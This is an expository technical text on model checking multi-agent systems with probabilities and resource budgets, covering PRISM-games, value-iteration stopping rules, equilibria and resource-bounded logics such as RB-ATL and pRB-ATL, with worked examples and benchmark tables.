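Expected costs need an extra pass. Suppose the caller wants to minimise the credits it spends before the task closes. If the program started from zero, it would stay there because idling costs nothing, although the true answer is 1.33. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore first run a pass that adds a small cost to every free step, which makes endless idling expensive. This gives an upper bound on the true cost, and a second pass with the real costs starts from that bound.

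### What the printed number guarantees

An unbounded formula has no last round, so the program needs a rule for stopping. Model checkers have traditionally stopped once the values barely change between rounds, which can give a badly wrong answer. For example, suppose a Markov chain stays in *open* with probability 0.999 at each step and moves to *done* or *harm* with probability 0.0005 each. The probability of ever reaching *done* is 0.5, because the two outcomes are equally likely and one of them must eventually happen. The first round gives 0.0005, so a rule that stops when values change by less than 0.001 returns 0.0005 instead of 0.5.

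Version 3.0 of PRISM-games tests the relative change, the change divided by the value. With a threshold of 0.001, this rule stops after about 690 rounds in the example, near 0.25, which is about half the true value. A smaller threshold would help here, but for every threshold there is a chain that converges slowly enough to make the rule stop too early. Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives no error bound for the values or the strategies that the tool produces.

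Values that start from zero can only rise towards the true one, so apart from rounding, the printed probability of reaching a target is never too high. An underestimate cannot make a formula like ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩ P≥0.93 [F *done*] pass the check when it is false. But it can make a limit on harm pass even though the model violates it, because the program then computes the highest probability of *harm* that the other agents can force. In the slow chain, it would print 0.25, or even 0.0005, for a true risk of 0.5.

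To fix this, the algorithm can compute an upper bound alongside the lower one and stop when the two are close. In the slow chain, the gap is multiplied by 0.999 each round, so it takes about 6,900 rounds to fall below 0.001, but the answer is then guaranteed to be within 0.001 of the true probability.

Sound value iteration is often faster. It tracks the probabilities of having reached the target within k steps and of still being undecided, and extrapolates the rest as a geometric series. In the slow chain, a single step gives 0.0005/(1 − 0.999) = 0.5, the exact answer. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) develops this method for turn-based games. When agents have choices, plain extrapolation can overshoot because the best action may change as the values change. The method therefore limits each extrapolation to the range in which the current action is still relevant.

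### Upper bounds that get stuck

When agents can stay in the same states forever, a simple upper bound may never decrease. If V = 1 in the caller's matrix, calling gives 0.95 in the worst case but idling gives 1, so the upper bound remains 1 in every round. Every number from 0.933 to 1 satisfies the equation for *open*, because idling preserves whatever value the program has already assigned to that state. An end component is a set of states that the players can jointly choose never to leave, such as *open*.

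The solution is to "deflate" the bound, which means lowering it to the best value available from behaviour that leaves the end component. For the caller, the only way to leave is to call:

| Round | Lower bound | Plain upper bound | Deflated upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7000 | 1 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | 0.8750 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.9188 | 1 | 0.9344 |
| 4 | 0.9297 | 1 | 0.9336 |
| 5 | 0.9324 | 1 | 0.9334 |

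After five rounds the answer is certain to within 0.001.

Two-sided stopping rules for value iteration work for decision processes and turn-based games, but for a long time there was no correct rule for concurrent games, in which players choose simultaneously. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gave the first. According to the paper, a rule published in 2009 sometimes returned "upper bounds" below the true value, and a second attempt in 2019 failed to converge in games with end components.

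They explain the difficulty with a game in which a player hides and wants to get home dry, while an opponent holds a single snowball. If the player runs as the opponent throws, the player gets wet. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player has a 1/3 chance each to get home, to slip and get wet, or to stay put. If the opponent throws while the player is hiding, the snowball is gone and the player gets home. If the player hides and the opponent waits, nothing changes.

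The value v of this game satisfies v = (1 + v)/(4 − 2v), which has the solutions 1/2 and 1, and the true value is 1/2. The lower bound rises towards it through 0.25 and 0.36, while the plain upper bound stays at 1. The player has to run at some point, but running with any noticeable probability gives the opponent a chance to hit. The player therefore does best by running with a small nonzero probability in each round, and the smaller the better. This gets the player arbitrarily close to 1/2, but no strategy reaches it.

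Deflating this game is hard because no strategy is best among those that leave the hiding place. Under the current upper bound, any strategy that sometimes runs looks worse than one that runs less often, and in the limit the player hides forever. Grobelna and colleagues solve this by computing the value of running against only the opponent's replies that keep the player trapped (here, the reply of waiting). This lowers the upper bound from 1 to 2/3, then to 5/9, and on towards 1/2. If an end component has several exits, the algorithm lowers the bound to the value of the best exit, sets aside the states where that exit is found, and repeats the procedure on the end components among the remaining states.

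Their paper proves that the method always terminates at any chosen precision but leaves an implementation in PRISM-games to future work. Tool support is better for models with a single decision-maker, where Volk and colleagues describe checkers as computing probabilities to within a guaranteed precision.

Users can check a concurrent game indirectly by fixing the strategy that PRISM-games produced for the coalition, which leaves a Markov decision process in which only the other agents choose. Two-sided bounds on that process then certify what the strategy guarantees, including an upper bound on the probability of harm. The bounds don't show that the strategy is the best one, but that matters little for a safety constraint.

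### Agents with different goals

The computation so far treats the agents outside the coalition as enemies. When both sides have goals of their own, PRISM-games 3.0 can look for a Nash equilibrium instead. Suppose that two agents, A and B, share a service that fails if both use it at once. Each entry below gives A's probability of finishing its task, followed by B's:

| | B sends | B waits |
|---|---|---|
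| A sends | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| A waits | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one agent sends and the other waits. In the third, each agent sends with probability 0.4 and finishes with probability 0.54. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its own probability of finishing from 0.7 to 0.9 by sending.

PRISM-games chooses a social-welfare optimal equilibrium, meaning one with the highest total, or one with the lowest total if the values are to be minimised. Here two equilibria tie at 1.2. The tool breaks ties in favour of the first player in the formula, so it reports 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. Naming B first would reverse the figures. The mathematics does not guarantee that real agents will settle on the same equilibrium. If each acts on the one it prefers, both send and fail. An equilibrium value is therefore a prediction that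 depends on coordination, and is a much weaker assurance than the value against hostile opponents.

In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator coordinates the agents by drawing a pair of actions at random and privately telling each agent only its own action, and neither agent gains by disobeying. If the mediator chooses "A sends, B waits", "A waits, B sends" and "both wait" with probability 1/3 each, an agent told to wait knows that the other will send half the time. Waiting gives it 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, while sending would give 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it obeys. An agent told to send knows that the other will wait, so it also obeys, since sending gives 0.9 and waiting gives 0.7. Each agent finishes with probability 0.633, and the total of 1.27 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of this game. The best correlated equilibrium of such a matrix is also easier to find, since a linear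 program is enough. Version 3.0 computes only Nash equilibria.

To find equilibria in longer games, the tool runs value iteration with two matrices per state, one for each side's payoff. It passes these to a solver for logical constraints, which lists all the equilibria, and keeps one with the highest total payoff. In one family of test games with 12 actions per player, there were 523,251 equilibria, and the faster of two solvers took 6,368 seconds to find them.

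Once one side has reached its goal or can no longer reach it, the program assumes that this side helps the other. Helping does not lower that side's own chance of success and is needed for the highest total, but real agents may not help. If the formula has no step bound, the program also requires that each side will, with probability 1, eventually reach its goal or become unable to reach it, however the agents behave. The caller's game fails this condition because it may never stop, but adding a step bound to the formula avoids the problem.

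The equilibria must also be subgame-perfect. Exact equilibria may not exist for unbounded goals, so the tool computes approximate ones, in which no side can gain more than a small ε by switching strategy. In all the case studies, ε was 0.

The probability can change considerably depending on whether opponents are assumed to be hostile or to play an equilibrium strategy. In one case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and must swap corners without crashing, while obstacles deflect a quarter of their moves. If the other robot is assumed to be hostile, a robot can guarantee success with probability 0.912 on a 5×5 grid and 0.958 on a 20×20 grid. In equilibrium, both robots succeed with probability 1 on every grid of at least 4×4, since they have unlimited time to avoid each other.

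### Complexity, sizes and times

In theory, simultaneous choices make the problem much harder:

| Question | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the value at least r, with one decision-maker? | polynomial time |
| The same in a turn-based game | NP ∩ coNP |
| The same in a concurrent game | polynomial space |
| Finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium for reachability goals in a two-player concurrent game | complete for polynomial space |
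| Is a given set of strategies a Nash equilibrium, with a time limit? | complete for exponential time |
| Is it a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a time limit? | polynomial space |

The last two results are from Rajasekaran and Vardi. The third row means that the NP ∩ coNP bound for PATL is established only for turn-based games. The polynomial-space method for concurrent games translates the question into a formula about real numbers, and Grobelna and colleagues consider the method impractical. Value iteration may need a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. Two-sided bounds do not improve this worst case, but they let the program stop early, with a guarantee, when a game is easier.

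Many games are. Kwiatkowska and colleagues ran their case studies on a 2.10 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. The times below are in seconds and exclude building the model:

| Model | States | Transitions (millions) | Hostile opponents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a 16×16 grid, expected steps to the goal | 65,026 | 4.2 | 104 | 3,284 |
| Robots on a 24×24 grid, expected steps to the goal | 330,626 | 23.0 | 802 | not reported |
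| Robots on a 24×24 grid, chance of success within 24 steps | 330,626 | 23.0 | 232 | 1,740 |
| Network of service providers | 714,849 | 3.5 | 6,805 | not reported |
| Investors over 48 months | 1,972,773 | 10.4 | 3,165 | not reported |
| Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel | 3,334,681 | 17.8 | 4,150 | 2,850 |

Solving the matrices takes most of the time, so the number of actions matters more than the number of agents. The Aloha model is the largest in the table, but its users have a real choice in very few states. In the network of service providers, one side has up to 16 actions and the other up to 8, and the check takes longer than Aloha's with about a fifth of the states. If the agents have choices in almost every state, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put the limit for a two-hour run at hundreds of thousands of states against hostile opponents and tens of thousands for equilibria,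 although their robot check with a limit of 24 steps exceeded that. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the tool to probabilities known only within intervals, and reports that checks against hostile opponents perform about as well as with exact probabilities.

The number of states is a poor predictor of how long it takes to compute equilibria. In a model of three users sharing a channel, a version with 122,948 states took 1,646 seconds, while one with 138,916 states took 98 seconds.

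## Adding budgets: what agents can do with limited resources

In 2010 Alechina, Logan, Nguyen and Rakib introduced resource-bounded ATL (RB-ATL), which attaches a hard budget to the coalition in an ATL formula. The formula ⟨⟨A<sup>b</sup>⟩⟩ F φ is true if coalition A has a strategy that reaches φ without using more than b, whatever the other agents do.

Every action has a cost vector, a list with one whole number for each type of resource. If the first entry counts credits and the second thousands of tokens, a call might use (1, 2) and a review (1, 1). A coalition that does both at once uses the sum, (2, 3). Only the coalition's resource use is counted, not its opponents'. Idling uses no resources and is always available.

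As in plain ATL, chance counts as an opponent, so no budget would help the caller and the reviewer under their old rules. Suppose instead that a reviewed call never causes harm and that the bank's interface requires at most two retries. The state *open* then splits into *open*, *open₁* and *open₂*, by the number of retries so far, and a reviewed call from *open₂* always finishes the task. Together the two agents can force *done* with a budget of (6, 9), which is enough for three reviewed calls. The caller cannot force *done* alone with any budget, because the reviewer may idle and a plain call may end in harm.

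### Checking a budget

To check such a formula, a program can compute the set of states from which the coalition wins for every budget up to the stated one. A state belongs to the set for budget d if the target already holds there. It also belongs if the coalition has a joint action with some cost c ≤ d such that every possible next state is in the set for d − c. For the caller and the reviewer, counting only credits, this gives:

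| Credits left | States from which the two can force *done* |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | *done* |
| 2 or 3 | *done*, *open₂* |
| 4 or 5 | *done*, *open₂*, *open₁* |
| 6 | all except *harm* |

With tokens included, the program needs 70 sets, one for each combination of credits (0 to 6) and tokens in thousands (0 to 9). A third resource with a limit of 9 would raise that to 700. The work grows exponentially with the number of resource types. *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (Della Monica, Napoli and Parente, 2013) gives the running time for RB-ATL as |φ|<sup>2r+1</sup> × |G|, where |φ| is the length of the formula, |G| is the size of the model and r is the number of resource types. The exponent is 3 for one resource and 7 for three.

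The time is also exponential in the number of digits in the limit, because raising it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens adds one digit to the formula but multiplies the number of sets by ten. Counting tokens in thousands removes three digits, and if the modeller rounds each action's token use up and the budget down, a strategy that fits the budget in the model also fits it in reality.

### Other rules for resources

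Later logics change what happens to resources and who has to pay. These changes decide whether the problem is still decidable, meaning that some algorithm gives the right answer for every model and formula:

| Rule for resources | Practical case | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only consume | prepaid credits without refunds | yes |
| Every action consumes, even waiting | tokens, time | yes |
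| Actions also produce, up to a cap | a rate limit that refills | yes |
| Production without a cap, only the coalition pays | a trading agent that reinvests its profits | yes |
| Production without a cap, opponents pay too | a trading agent among rivals with limited funds | no |
| Production without a cap, a sub-agent continues with what is left | a parent agent that delegates | not in general |
| Shared pool with a cap | an account that others also draw on | yes |
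| Shared pool without a cap | a department budget that grants top up | only with one such resource |

RB-ATL can model prepaid credits without changes, but it does not quite fit tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, because a language-model agent uses some even to decide to do nothing. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018) studies models in which every action uses up at least one unit of a resource that nobody can replenish. Its examples are time, a non-rechargeable battery and a satellite's propellant.

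With a diminishing resource, every run has at most as many steps as the budget has units. In ATL without budgets, no algorithm can decide what three or more agents can force if they see only part of the system but remember everything they have seen. The limit on steps makes this problem solvable, even if the agents can produce other resources without limit. When agents see the whole system, checking whether a model satisfies a formula takes memory polynomial in the size of both, if a budget of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols.

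"Always" is weaker in these models because it covers only the time until the budget runs out. An agent might schedule a payment for the next day and then use its last token. If the model ends there, "always not *harm*" can be true even though the payment causes harm later.

### Refills and earnings

A rate limit might allow 60 requests a minute and restore them as time passes, so waiting is an action that produces requests. Unused requests do not accumulate beyond 60, so the balance takes only 61 values and the modeller can make it part of the state. Bulling and Farwer, in *On the (Un-)Decidability of Model Checking Resource-Bounded Agents*, define a version of their logic with the same kind of cap, where each agent can hold at most k units of a resource and loses any excess. This leaves finitely many combinations of state and balance, so ordinary ATL model checking is enough.

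A trading agent's balance has no such ceiling. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2018) extends RB-ATL to this case as RB±ATL. The budget applies at every moment of a run, so a coalition can spend more than it started with only after earning the difference.

In one example, agent 1 can turn one unit of resource 2 into two units of resource 1, and then needs five units of resource 1 to reach its goal. Alone, it must start with three units of resource 1 and one of resource 2, written (3, 1). Agent 2 can trade one unit of resource 1 for one unit of resource 2 and return to the starting state. If the two cooperate, each round trip gains them one unit of resource 1. After three round trips, a starting budget of (0, 1) has grown to the (3, 1) that agent 1 needs.

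A search through such a model could go on forever, because the balance can grow without limit. The algorithm tries the coalition's actions one after another and keeps track of the balance. When it returns to a state it has already visited on the same path, it compares the two balances:

- If no balance has grown, the loop is useless and the search gives up on this path.
- If some balances have grown and none has shrunk, the coalition could repeat the loop as often as it likes, so the algorithm sets the growing balances to infinity.
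- If some have grown and others have shrunk, the search continues.

These rules apply to goals the coalition must reach. For "always" formulas, a loop that does not reduce any balance proves success, since the coalition can stay in it forever. The search always ends because any infinite sequence of balance vectors contains one that is at least as large, in every entry, as some earlier one.

*On the Complexity of Resource-Bounded Logics* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2018) proves that model checking RB±ATL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, whichever algorithm is used. Exponential time is enough if the number of resource types is fixed. The paper also shows how to compute the smallest sufficient budgets, so users need not guess a budget and test it. There may be several. For example, an agent that can either buy data with credits or collect it using tokens has two minimal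 budgets, neither of which is smaller than the other.

The budget in RB-ATL and RB±ATL belongs to the whole coalition. Alechina (2015), in *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents*, gives an example in which one sensor uses a unit of energy to watch for a bad event while another gains a unit by charging. Their net energy use is zero, so the pair can detect every bad event with a budget of zero. This holds for agents that share a supply of energy but not, as Alechina acknowledges, for sensors with separate batteries. A modeller can track each battery separately by treating each agent's energy as a distinct resource, although this makes verification slower.

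### Why some budget questions have no algorithm

RAL, the resource agent logic of Bulling and Farwer, is more expressive than RB±ATL in two respects. It can limit the opponents' resources as well, and a nested formula can continue with whatever the agents have left at that point. With uncapped production, either feature can make the problem undecidable. The proof shows that a model checker for RAL could solve a problem that is known to have no algorithm, the halting problem for counter machines:

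1. A counter machine has a finite number of states and two counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. At each step, it checks which counters are zero, adds or subtracts 1, and moves to another state. Despite their simplicity, such machines can compute anything that a computer can, and no algorithm can tell for every one of them whether it ever halts.
2. To imitate the machine, the model gets one state for each machine state and two resources whose balances stand for the counters. Adding 1 becomes an action that produces a unit, and subtracting 1 becomes an action that costs a unit. Subtracting from zero is impossible because the agent cannot pay.
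3. The difficulty is the check for zero. If an agent can afford an action that costs one unit, the balance is at least 1, but there is no action that only an agent with an empty account can take. A run could therefore follow an instruction meant for an empty counter while the counter is at 5.
4. The model prevents this with an extra state before each such instruction. There, an additional action costs one unit of the resource that should be zero and leads to *error*. The agent can afford this action only if the run has broken the rules.
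5. The formula then requires a run that reaches *halt* and on which no agent can ever afford the move to *error*. Such a run exists exactly if the machine halts. If a model checker could evaluate this formula correctly for every such model, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The fifth step needs a nested formula to check the remaining balance, but an opponent can do this check without nesting. In every extra state, the opponent tries to move to *error*, and it succeeds only if the balance is not zero. This works only because the opponent's moves consume resources, since an opponent with unlimited resources could always make the move. More generally, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues report that games on counters are undecidable when both players can change the counters freely, even if one player's goal is just to reach a certain state. Such games are decidable if only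 one player can change the counters. RB±ATL is in this second group because its opponents' actions consume no resources.

The proof also shows why production matters. If actions only consume resources, balances never exceed their starting values, so the model has finitely many combinations of state and balance. The balances therefore cannot store the results of an arbitrarily long computation.

Small differences in what counts as a run can also change the answer. In RAL, a run ends when the agents lack the resources for any further action. Bulling and Farwer consider a variant that ignores these runs, so a strategy may count as successful only because the agent runs out of resources on every run where it would have failed. With uncapped production, the variant is undecidable even if only the coalition needs resources to act and every nested formula starts with a fresh budget. According to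 Alechina's overview, it becomes decidable again if every agent can always idle without using resources, because then no run has to end.

### Delegating part of a budget

A parent agent that hands work to a sub-agent can give it a fixed allowance or let it spend whatever is left. RAL can express both. With a fixed allowance of 4 credits, the formula is

⟨⟨parent<sup>10</sup>⟩⟩ F (*briefed* ∧ ⟨⟨sub<sup>4</sup>⟩⟩ F *done*)

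The formula requires that the parent can brief the sub-agent using at most 10 credits, and that the sub-agent can then finish with a budget of 4. It doesn't connect the two budgets, so it can be true even if the parent has spent all 10 credits by the time of the briefing, leaving none for the sub-agent.

The other version uses an arrow for the resources that remain:

⟨⟨parent, sub<sup>10</sup>⟩⟩ F (*briefed* ∧ ⟨⟨sub<sup>↓</sup>⟩⟩ F *done*)

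Here the balance carries over from the outer formula to the inner one. With uncapped production, such formulas are undecidable in general, even if only the coalition's resource use is counted. According to Alechina, however, they are decidable if every agent can always idle without using resources and no coalition formula appears under a "not". Under these conditions, an engineer can check whether the sub-agent will have enough left to finish. Checking whether it will have too little left to do some kind of damage needs a "not", so it doesn't meet these conditions.

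Most real delegation avoids the problem because the agents only spend credits. The modeller can then treat the parent's credits and the sub-agent's credits as two resources and add an action that transfers a 4-credit allowance from the parent's budget to the sub-agent's. This action produces a resource for the sub-agent, but the total never grows, so the number of possible balances is finite and the check is decidable.

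### An account that others can drain

RB-ATL does not count the resources that opponents consume. Della Monica and colleagues point out that a coalition may therefore be able to guarantee that "p always holds" in a model where its opponents consume resources forever, which no real supply could sustain. In their logic, priced resource-bounded ATL (PRB-ATL), all agents draw resources from a common pool. The similarly named pRB-ATL is a different logic that adds probabilities to RB-ATL.

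In PRB-ATL, agents buy resources from the pool with money, and the price can depend on how much is left, on the current state and on who is buying. A formula's budget gives each member of the coalition an amount of money. Opponents have unlimited money but cannot buy what the pool no longer contains. Agents may return resources, but the pool can never exceed its initial level, which keeps the number of situations finite and the problem decidable. Model checking takes exponential time in the worst case, even when the number of agents and resource types is fixed, because large amounts alone make the problem hard. It also takes exponential time when the amounts are small but there are many resource types.

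*Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (Bulling and Nguyen, 2015) removes the cap on the pool. Model checking is decidable with one uncapped resource but undecidable with two or more. In the paper's example, a university department has a travel budget of $4,000, and attending a conference costs $2,000, $1,000 or $500 per person, depending on the class of travel. The dean may choose any class, the two professors either of the two cheaper classes, and the three lecturers only the cheapest. The lecturers need $1,500 in total, but they cannot be sure of getting it because the dean and the professors can spend the whole $4,000. If the professors cooperate, all three lecturers can go, since the dean can spend at most $2,000.

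In this logic, opponents take their share of the resources first, so an agent on a shared account is guaranteed only what remains after all the others have taken as much as the model allows. If the model lets them draw without limit, the guaranteed budget is zero. For the guarantee to be useful, the model must limit each user's spending, and the real account must enforce the same limits.

### Implementations in MCMAS

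*Symbolic model-checking for resource-bounded ATL* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) implements RB-ATL in MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The implementation is symbolic, storing whole sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing the states one by one. *Symbolic Model Checking for One-Resource RB ATL* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) does the same for RB±ATL with a single resource and compares the symbolic method with a search that examines states individually.

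The test model is a series of car races between three agents. In each race, an agent can pay $1 to upgrade its engine by one type and $1 to take part. First place earns $3, second place $2 and third place $1. Agents with the same engine share a place. With three engine types, agent 1 starts with the worst engine and needs $3 to be certain of eventually coming first, enough for two upgrades and one race. If agent 2 cooperates, $1 is enough for both to win, because one can race and earn money while the other waits.

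The table gives the times in seconds on a quad-core 2.66 GHz processor. When agent 1 acts alone, its budget is the smallest that suffices, and the pair's budget is $1.

| Engine types | Agent 1 alone, symbolic | Agent 1 alone, state by state | Agents 1 and 2, symbolic | Agents 1 and 2, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 64 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6,793 | 19 | 15 |
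| 6 | 6.2 | over 3 hours | 30 | 115 |

For agent 1 alone, each additional engine type makes the state-by-state search about a hundred times slower and the symbolic method at most five times slower. For the pair, the symbolic method is faster only with six engine types. All the measurements come from one family of models with three agents, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform on other kinds of systems.

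The symbolic method relies on a single resource being useful only up to a limit. A coalition with enough money never needs to visit the same state twice on the way to its goal, so all budgets above the highest cost of a joint action times the number of states give the same answer. For the caller and the reviewer, this limit is 2 × 5 = 10 credits. When agents can exchange two resources for each other, it is unclear how much of each a plan might need, and in 2015 it was an open question whether the method could be extended to this case.

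A more practical use of RB-ATL is predicting how long a wireless sensor network will last. Alechina describes a case study of networks that use LEACH, a communication protocol, which tested whether the sensor closest to the base station could complete all rounds of the protocol with 80 units of energy. In this model, the sensor's battery is certain to last for 11 rounds, which take 33 days, but not for 13, which take 39.

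## Probability and budgets in one logic

RB-ATL treats chance as an opponent, and PATL has no budgets. Neither can express whether two agents can finish a task with probability at least 0.95 on four credits. Probabilistic resource-bounded ATL (pRB-ATL) can:

⟨⟨{caller, reviewer}<sup>4</sup>⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F *done*]

This formula is true at *open*, but it is false with three credits. Nguyen and Rakib first set out the logic in full in *A Probabilistic Logic for Resource-Bounded Multi-Agent Systems* (2019). Their 2023 article adds complete proofs, a tool and larger experiments.

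### Formulas and affordable strategies

The coalition formula has the form ⟨⟨A<sup>b</sup>⟩⟩P⋈v[ψ]. The budget b has one entry per resource type, either a whole number or ∞, and the other symbols have their PATL meanings. The path formula ψ can use "next", "until" with or without a step limit, and "not". These operators are enough to define "eventually" and "always". If every entry of b is ∞, the formula means the same as its PATL counterpart.

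The models are concurrent stochastic games in which every action has a cost vector and idling is free. Nguyen and Rakib call a strategy b-bounded if, after any history on which the coalition has spent c ≤ b, every joint action that the strategy chooses with positive probability costs at most b − c. This rules out even unlikely overspending.

The formula ⟨⟨A<sup>b</sup>⟩⟩P⋈v[ψ] holds at a state if A has a b-bounded strategy such that, for every strategy of the other agents, the runs satisfying ψ have total probability p with p ⋈ v. The budget b does not limit the other agents.

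Members of a coalition draw their actions independently in this logic, which limits how they can randomise when few credits remain. Suppose the caller and the reviewer have one credit left between them. If the caller calls with probability 0.5 and the reviewer reviews with probability 0.5, both act with probability 0.25 and use two credits, so the strategy is not 1-bounded. At most one of them can have a nonzero probability of taking an action that uses a credit.

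Idling uses no resources, so a run continues after the budget runs out, and "always not *harm*" also covers harm that occurs after that point. A nested coalition formula starts with a fresh budget.

### The recursion

As for PATL, the algorithm compares the coalition's value with the threshold. Let X<sub>k</sub><sup>b</sup>(q) be the value for reaching a target from state q within k steps on budget b. It is 1 if q is a target state, and 0 if q is not a target and k = 0. Otherwise,

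X<sub>k</sub><sup>b</sup>(q) = max<sub>m</sub> min<sub>m′</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> P(q,m,m′)(t) · X<sub>k−1</sub><sup>b−cost(m)</sup>(t)

Here m ranges over the coalition's joint actions within the budget b, and m′ over all the other agents' joint actions. P(q,m,m′)(t) is the probability of moving from q to t. For "φ until ψ", states where neither φ nor ψ holds get the value 0. For thresholds with ≤ or <, the maximum and the minimum swap.

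Without a step limit, the program keeps raising k until no value changes by more than a chosen ε. This stopping rule, like the one in PRISM-games, gives no error bound.

In the caller and reviewer example, only *open* needs any work. If the two form a coalition, a plain call costs them one credit and a reviewed call two. Writing X<sup>b</sup> for the value at *open* without a step limit, we get

X<sup>b</sup> = max(0.70 + 0.25 X<sup>b−1</sup>, 0.80 + 0.19 X<sup>b−2</sup>)

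with X<sup>0</sup> = 0, and with the second option available only from two credits. Idling would leave the value where it is. For the caller alone, the review costs nothing because the reviewer is now an opponent, but the reviewer's most damaging reply is never to review. The caller's value is then 0.70 plus 0.25 times its value with one credit less.

| Credits | Pair, plain call first | Pair, reviewed call first | Pair's value | Caller alone |
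|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | too expensive | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.932 |

With two credits, the best first move is a plain call, because a review would use the credit needed for a second attempt, which is worth more. With three, the best first move is a reviewed call, because the pair can still make a plain call if it has to retry. The caller alone never exceeds 0.933, however many credits it has, so the pair does about as well with three credits as the caller does with unlimited credits.

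A deadline can reverse the choice between plain and reviewed calls. If the pair has two credits but only one step left, it can't make a second attempt, so the reviewed call is better, with a probability of 0.80 against 0.70. With four credits and two steps, the pair should review both calls, which gives a probability of 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.952. Without the deadline, the pair would review the first call and then make up to two plain ones.

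The modeller can also give each agent its own budget by treating the two agents' credits as separate resources. If the caller has two credits and the reviewer has one, the recursion compares reviewing the first call (0.933) with saving the review for the second (0.70 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.900). Reviewing the first call is better because the second may never happen.

### Harm under the best plan

These strategies maximise the probability of success, and harm affects them only because a run ending in *harm* cannot reach *done*. With two credits, the best plan makes up to two plain calls and causes harm with probability 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625. A single reviewed call causes harm with probability 0.01. Compared with the reviewed call, the best plan raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.875 but makes harm about six times as likely.

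A larger budget does not always reduce the risk. Under the success-maximising plan, the probability of harm is 0.050 with one credit, 0.0625 with two, 0.020 with three, 0.022 with four and 0.014 with five. It rises from three credits to four because the extra credit allows another unreviewed attempt.

pRB-ATL inherits PATL's difficulty with two goals. The formulas ⟨⟨{caller, reviewer}<sup>2</sup>⟩⟩P≥0.87[F *done*] and ⟨⟨{caller, reviewer}<sup>2</sup>⟩⟩P≤0.01[F *harm*] are both true at *open*, but no single plan satisfies both. When the coalition contains every agent, nobody is left to oppose it, and the problem becomes a Markov decision process whose states record the balance. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) reduces questions about several goals in such a process to linear programming and approximates the trade-off curve between them.

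With two credits, the curve runs from a harm of 0.01 with success 0.80 to a harm of 0.0625 with success 0.875. If harm is limited to 0.03, the pair can reach a success of 0.829. To do this, the caller makes a call and the reviewer reviews it with probability 0.62. If the reviewer does not review it and the task is still open, the caller uses the second credit. Only the reviewer has to randomise, so the two don't need a shared source of randomness.

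### The firefighters

Nguyen and Rakib tested their tool on a building that is about to catch fire. In the version with two agents, each agent first chooses whether to sense (one unit of electricity). If neither does, the building burns down. Each agent can then pump (one unit each of electricity and water). The chance of putting the fire out while damage is still low depends on how many agents sensed and how many pump:

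| | One pumps | Both pump |
|---|---|---|
| One sensed | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Both sensed | 0.74 | 0.99 |

If this fails, the fire grows to medium and then to high severity, with another chance to pump at each stage.

One agent alone can guarantee "low damage" with probability 0.25, using two units of electricity and one of water, and further supplies do not raise this. Two agents together also guarantee 0.25 with that budget. One more unit of electricity lets both of them sense, which raises the guarantee to 0.74. With four units of electricity and two of water, both can sense and pump, which raises it to 0.99. In this model, a second sensor raises the guarantee more than a second pump does. If the pair uses three units of electricity and two of water to sense once and pump twice, the guarantee is only 0.49.

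Nguyen and Rakib invented the probabilities by dividing 0.99 into four equal steps and assigning them in order, so the study tests the algorithm but provides no evidence about real fires. The 2019 paper used a smaller model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 for the same three budgets.

One published result shows how a badly chosen target can mislead. When the target is "medium damage", one agent alone can guarantee it with probability only 0.057, because the hostile second agent can sense and pump early. The fire is then probably out before medium damage occurs, which the formula counts as a failure. When the target is "low or medium damage", the first agent can guarantee it with probability 0.25 on the same budget. A requirement should name every acceptable outcome, since otherwise an opponent can violate it by producing a better outcome than the one specified.

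Nguyen and Rakib increased the number of agents to 13 and gave the coalition two units of electricity and one of water per member. They ran the tool, a Python prototype, on a desktop computer with a 3.20 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The states, transitions and building times below are for the coalition of all agents.

| Agents | States | Transitions | Building the model (s) | Checking, one agent (s) | Checking, all agents (s) |
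|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,509 | 12,366 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 52,310 | 631,728 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 192,827 | 18,173,790 | 3.60 | 6.80 | 82 |
| 11 | 506,792 | 381,521,232 | 49 | 96 | 2,090 |
| 12 | 666,959 | 1,004,507,694 | 98 | 203 | 5,828 |
| 13 | 861,902 | 2,597,327,760 | 217 | 450 | 14,417 |

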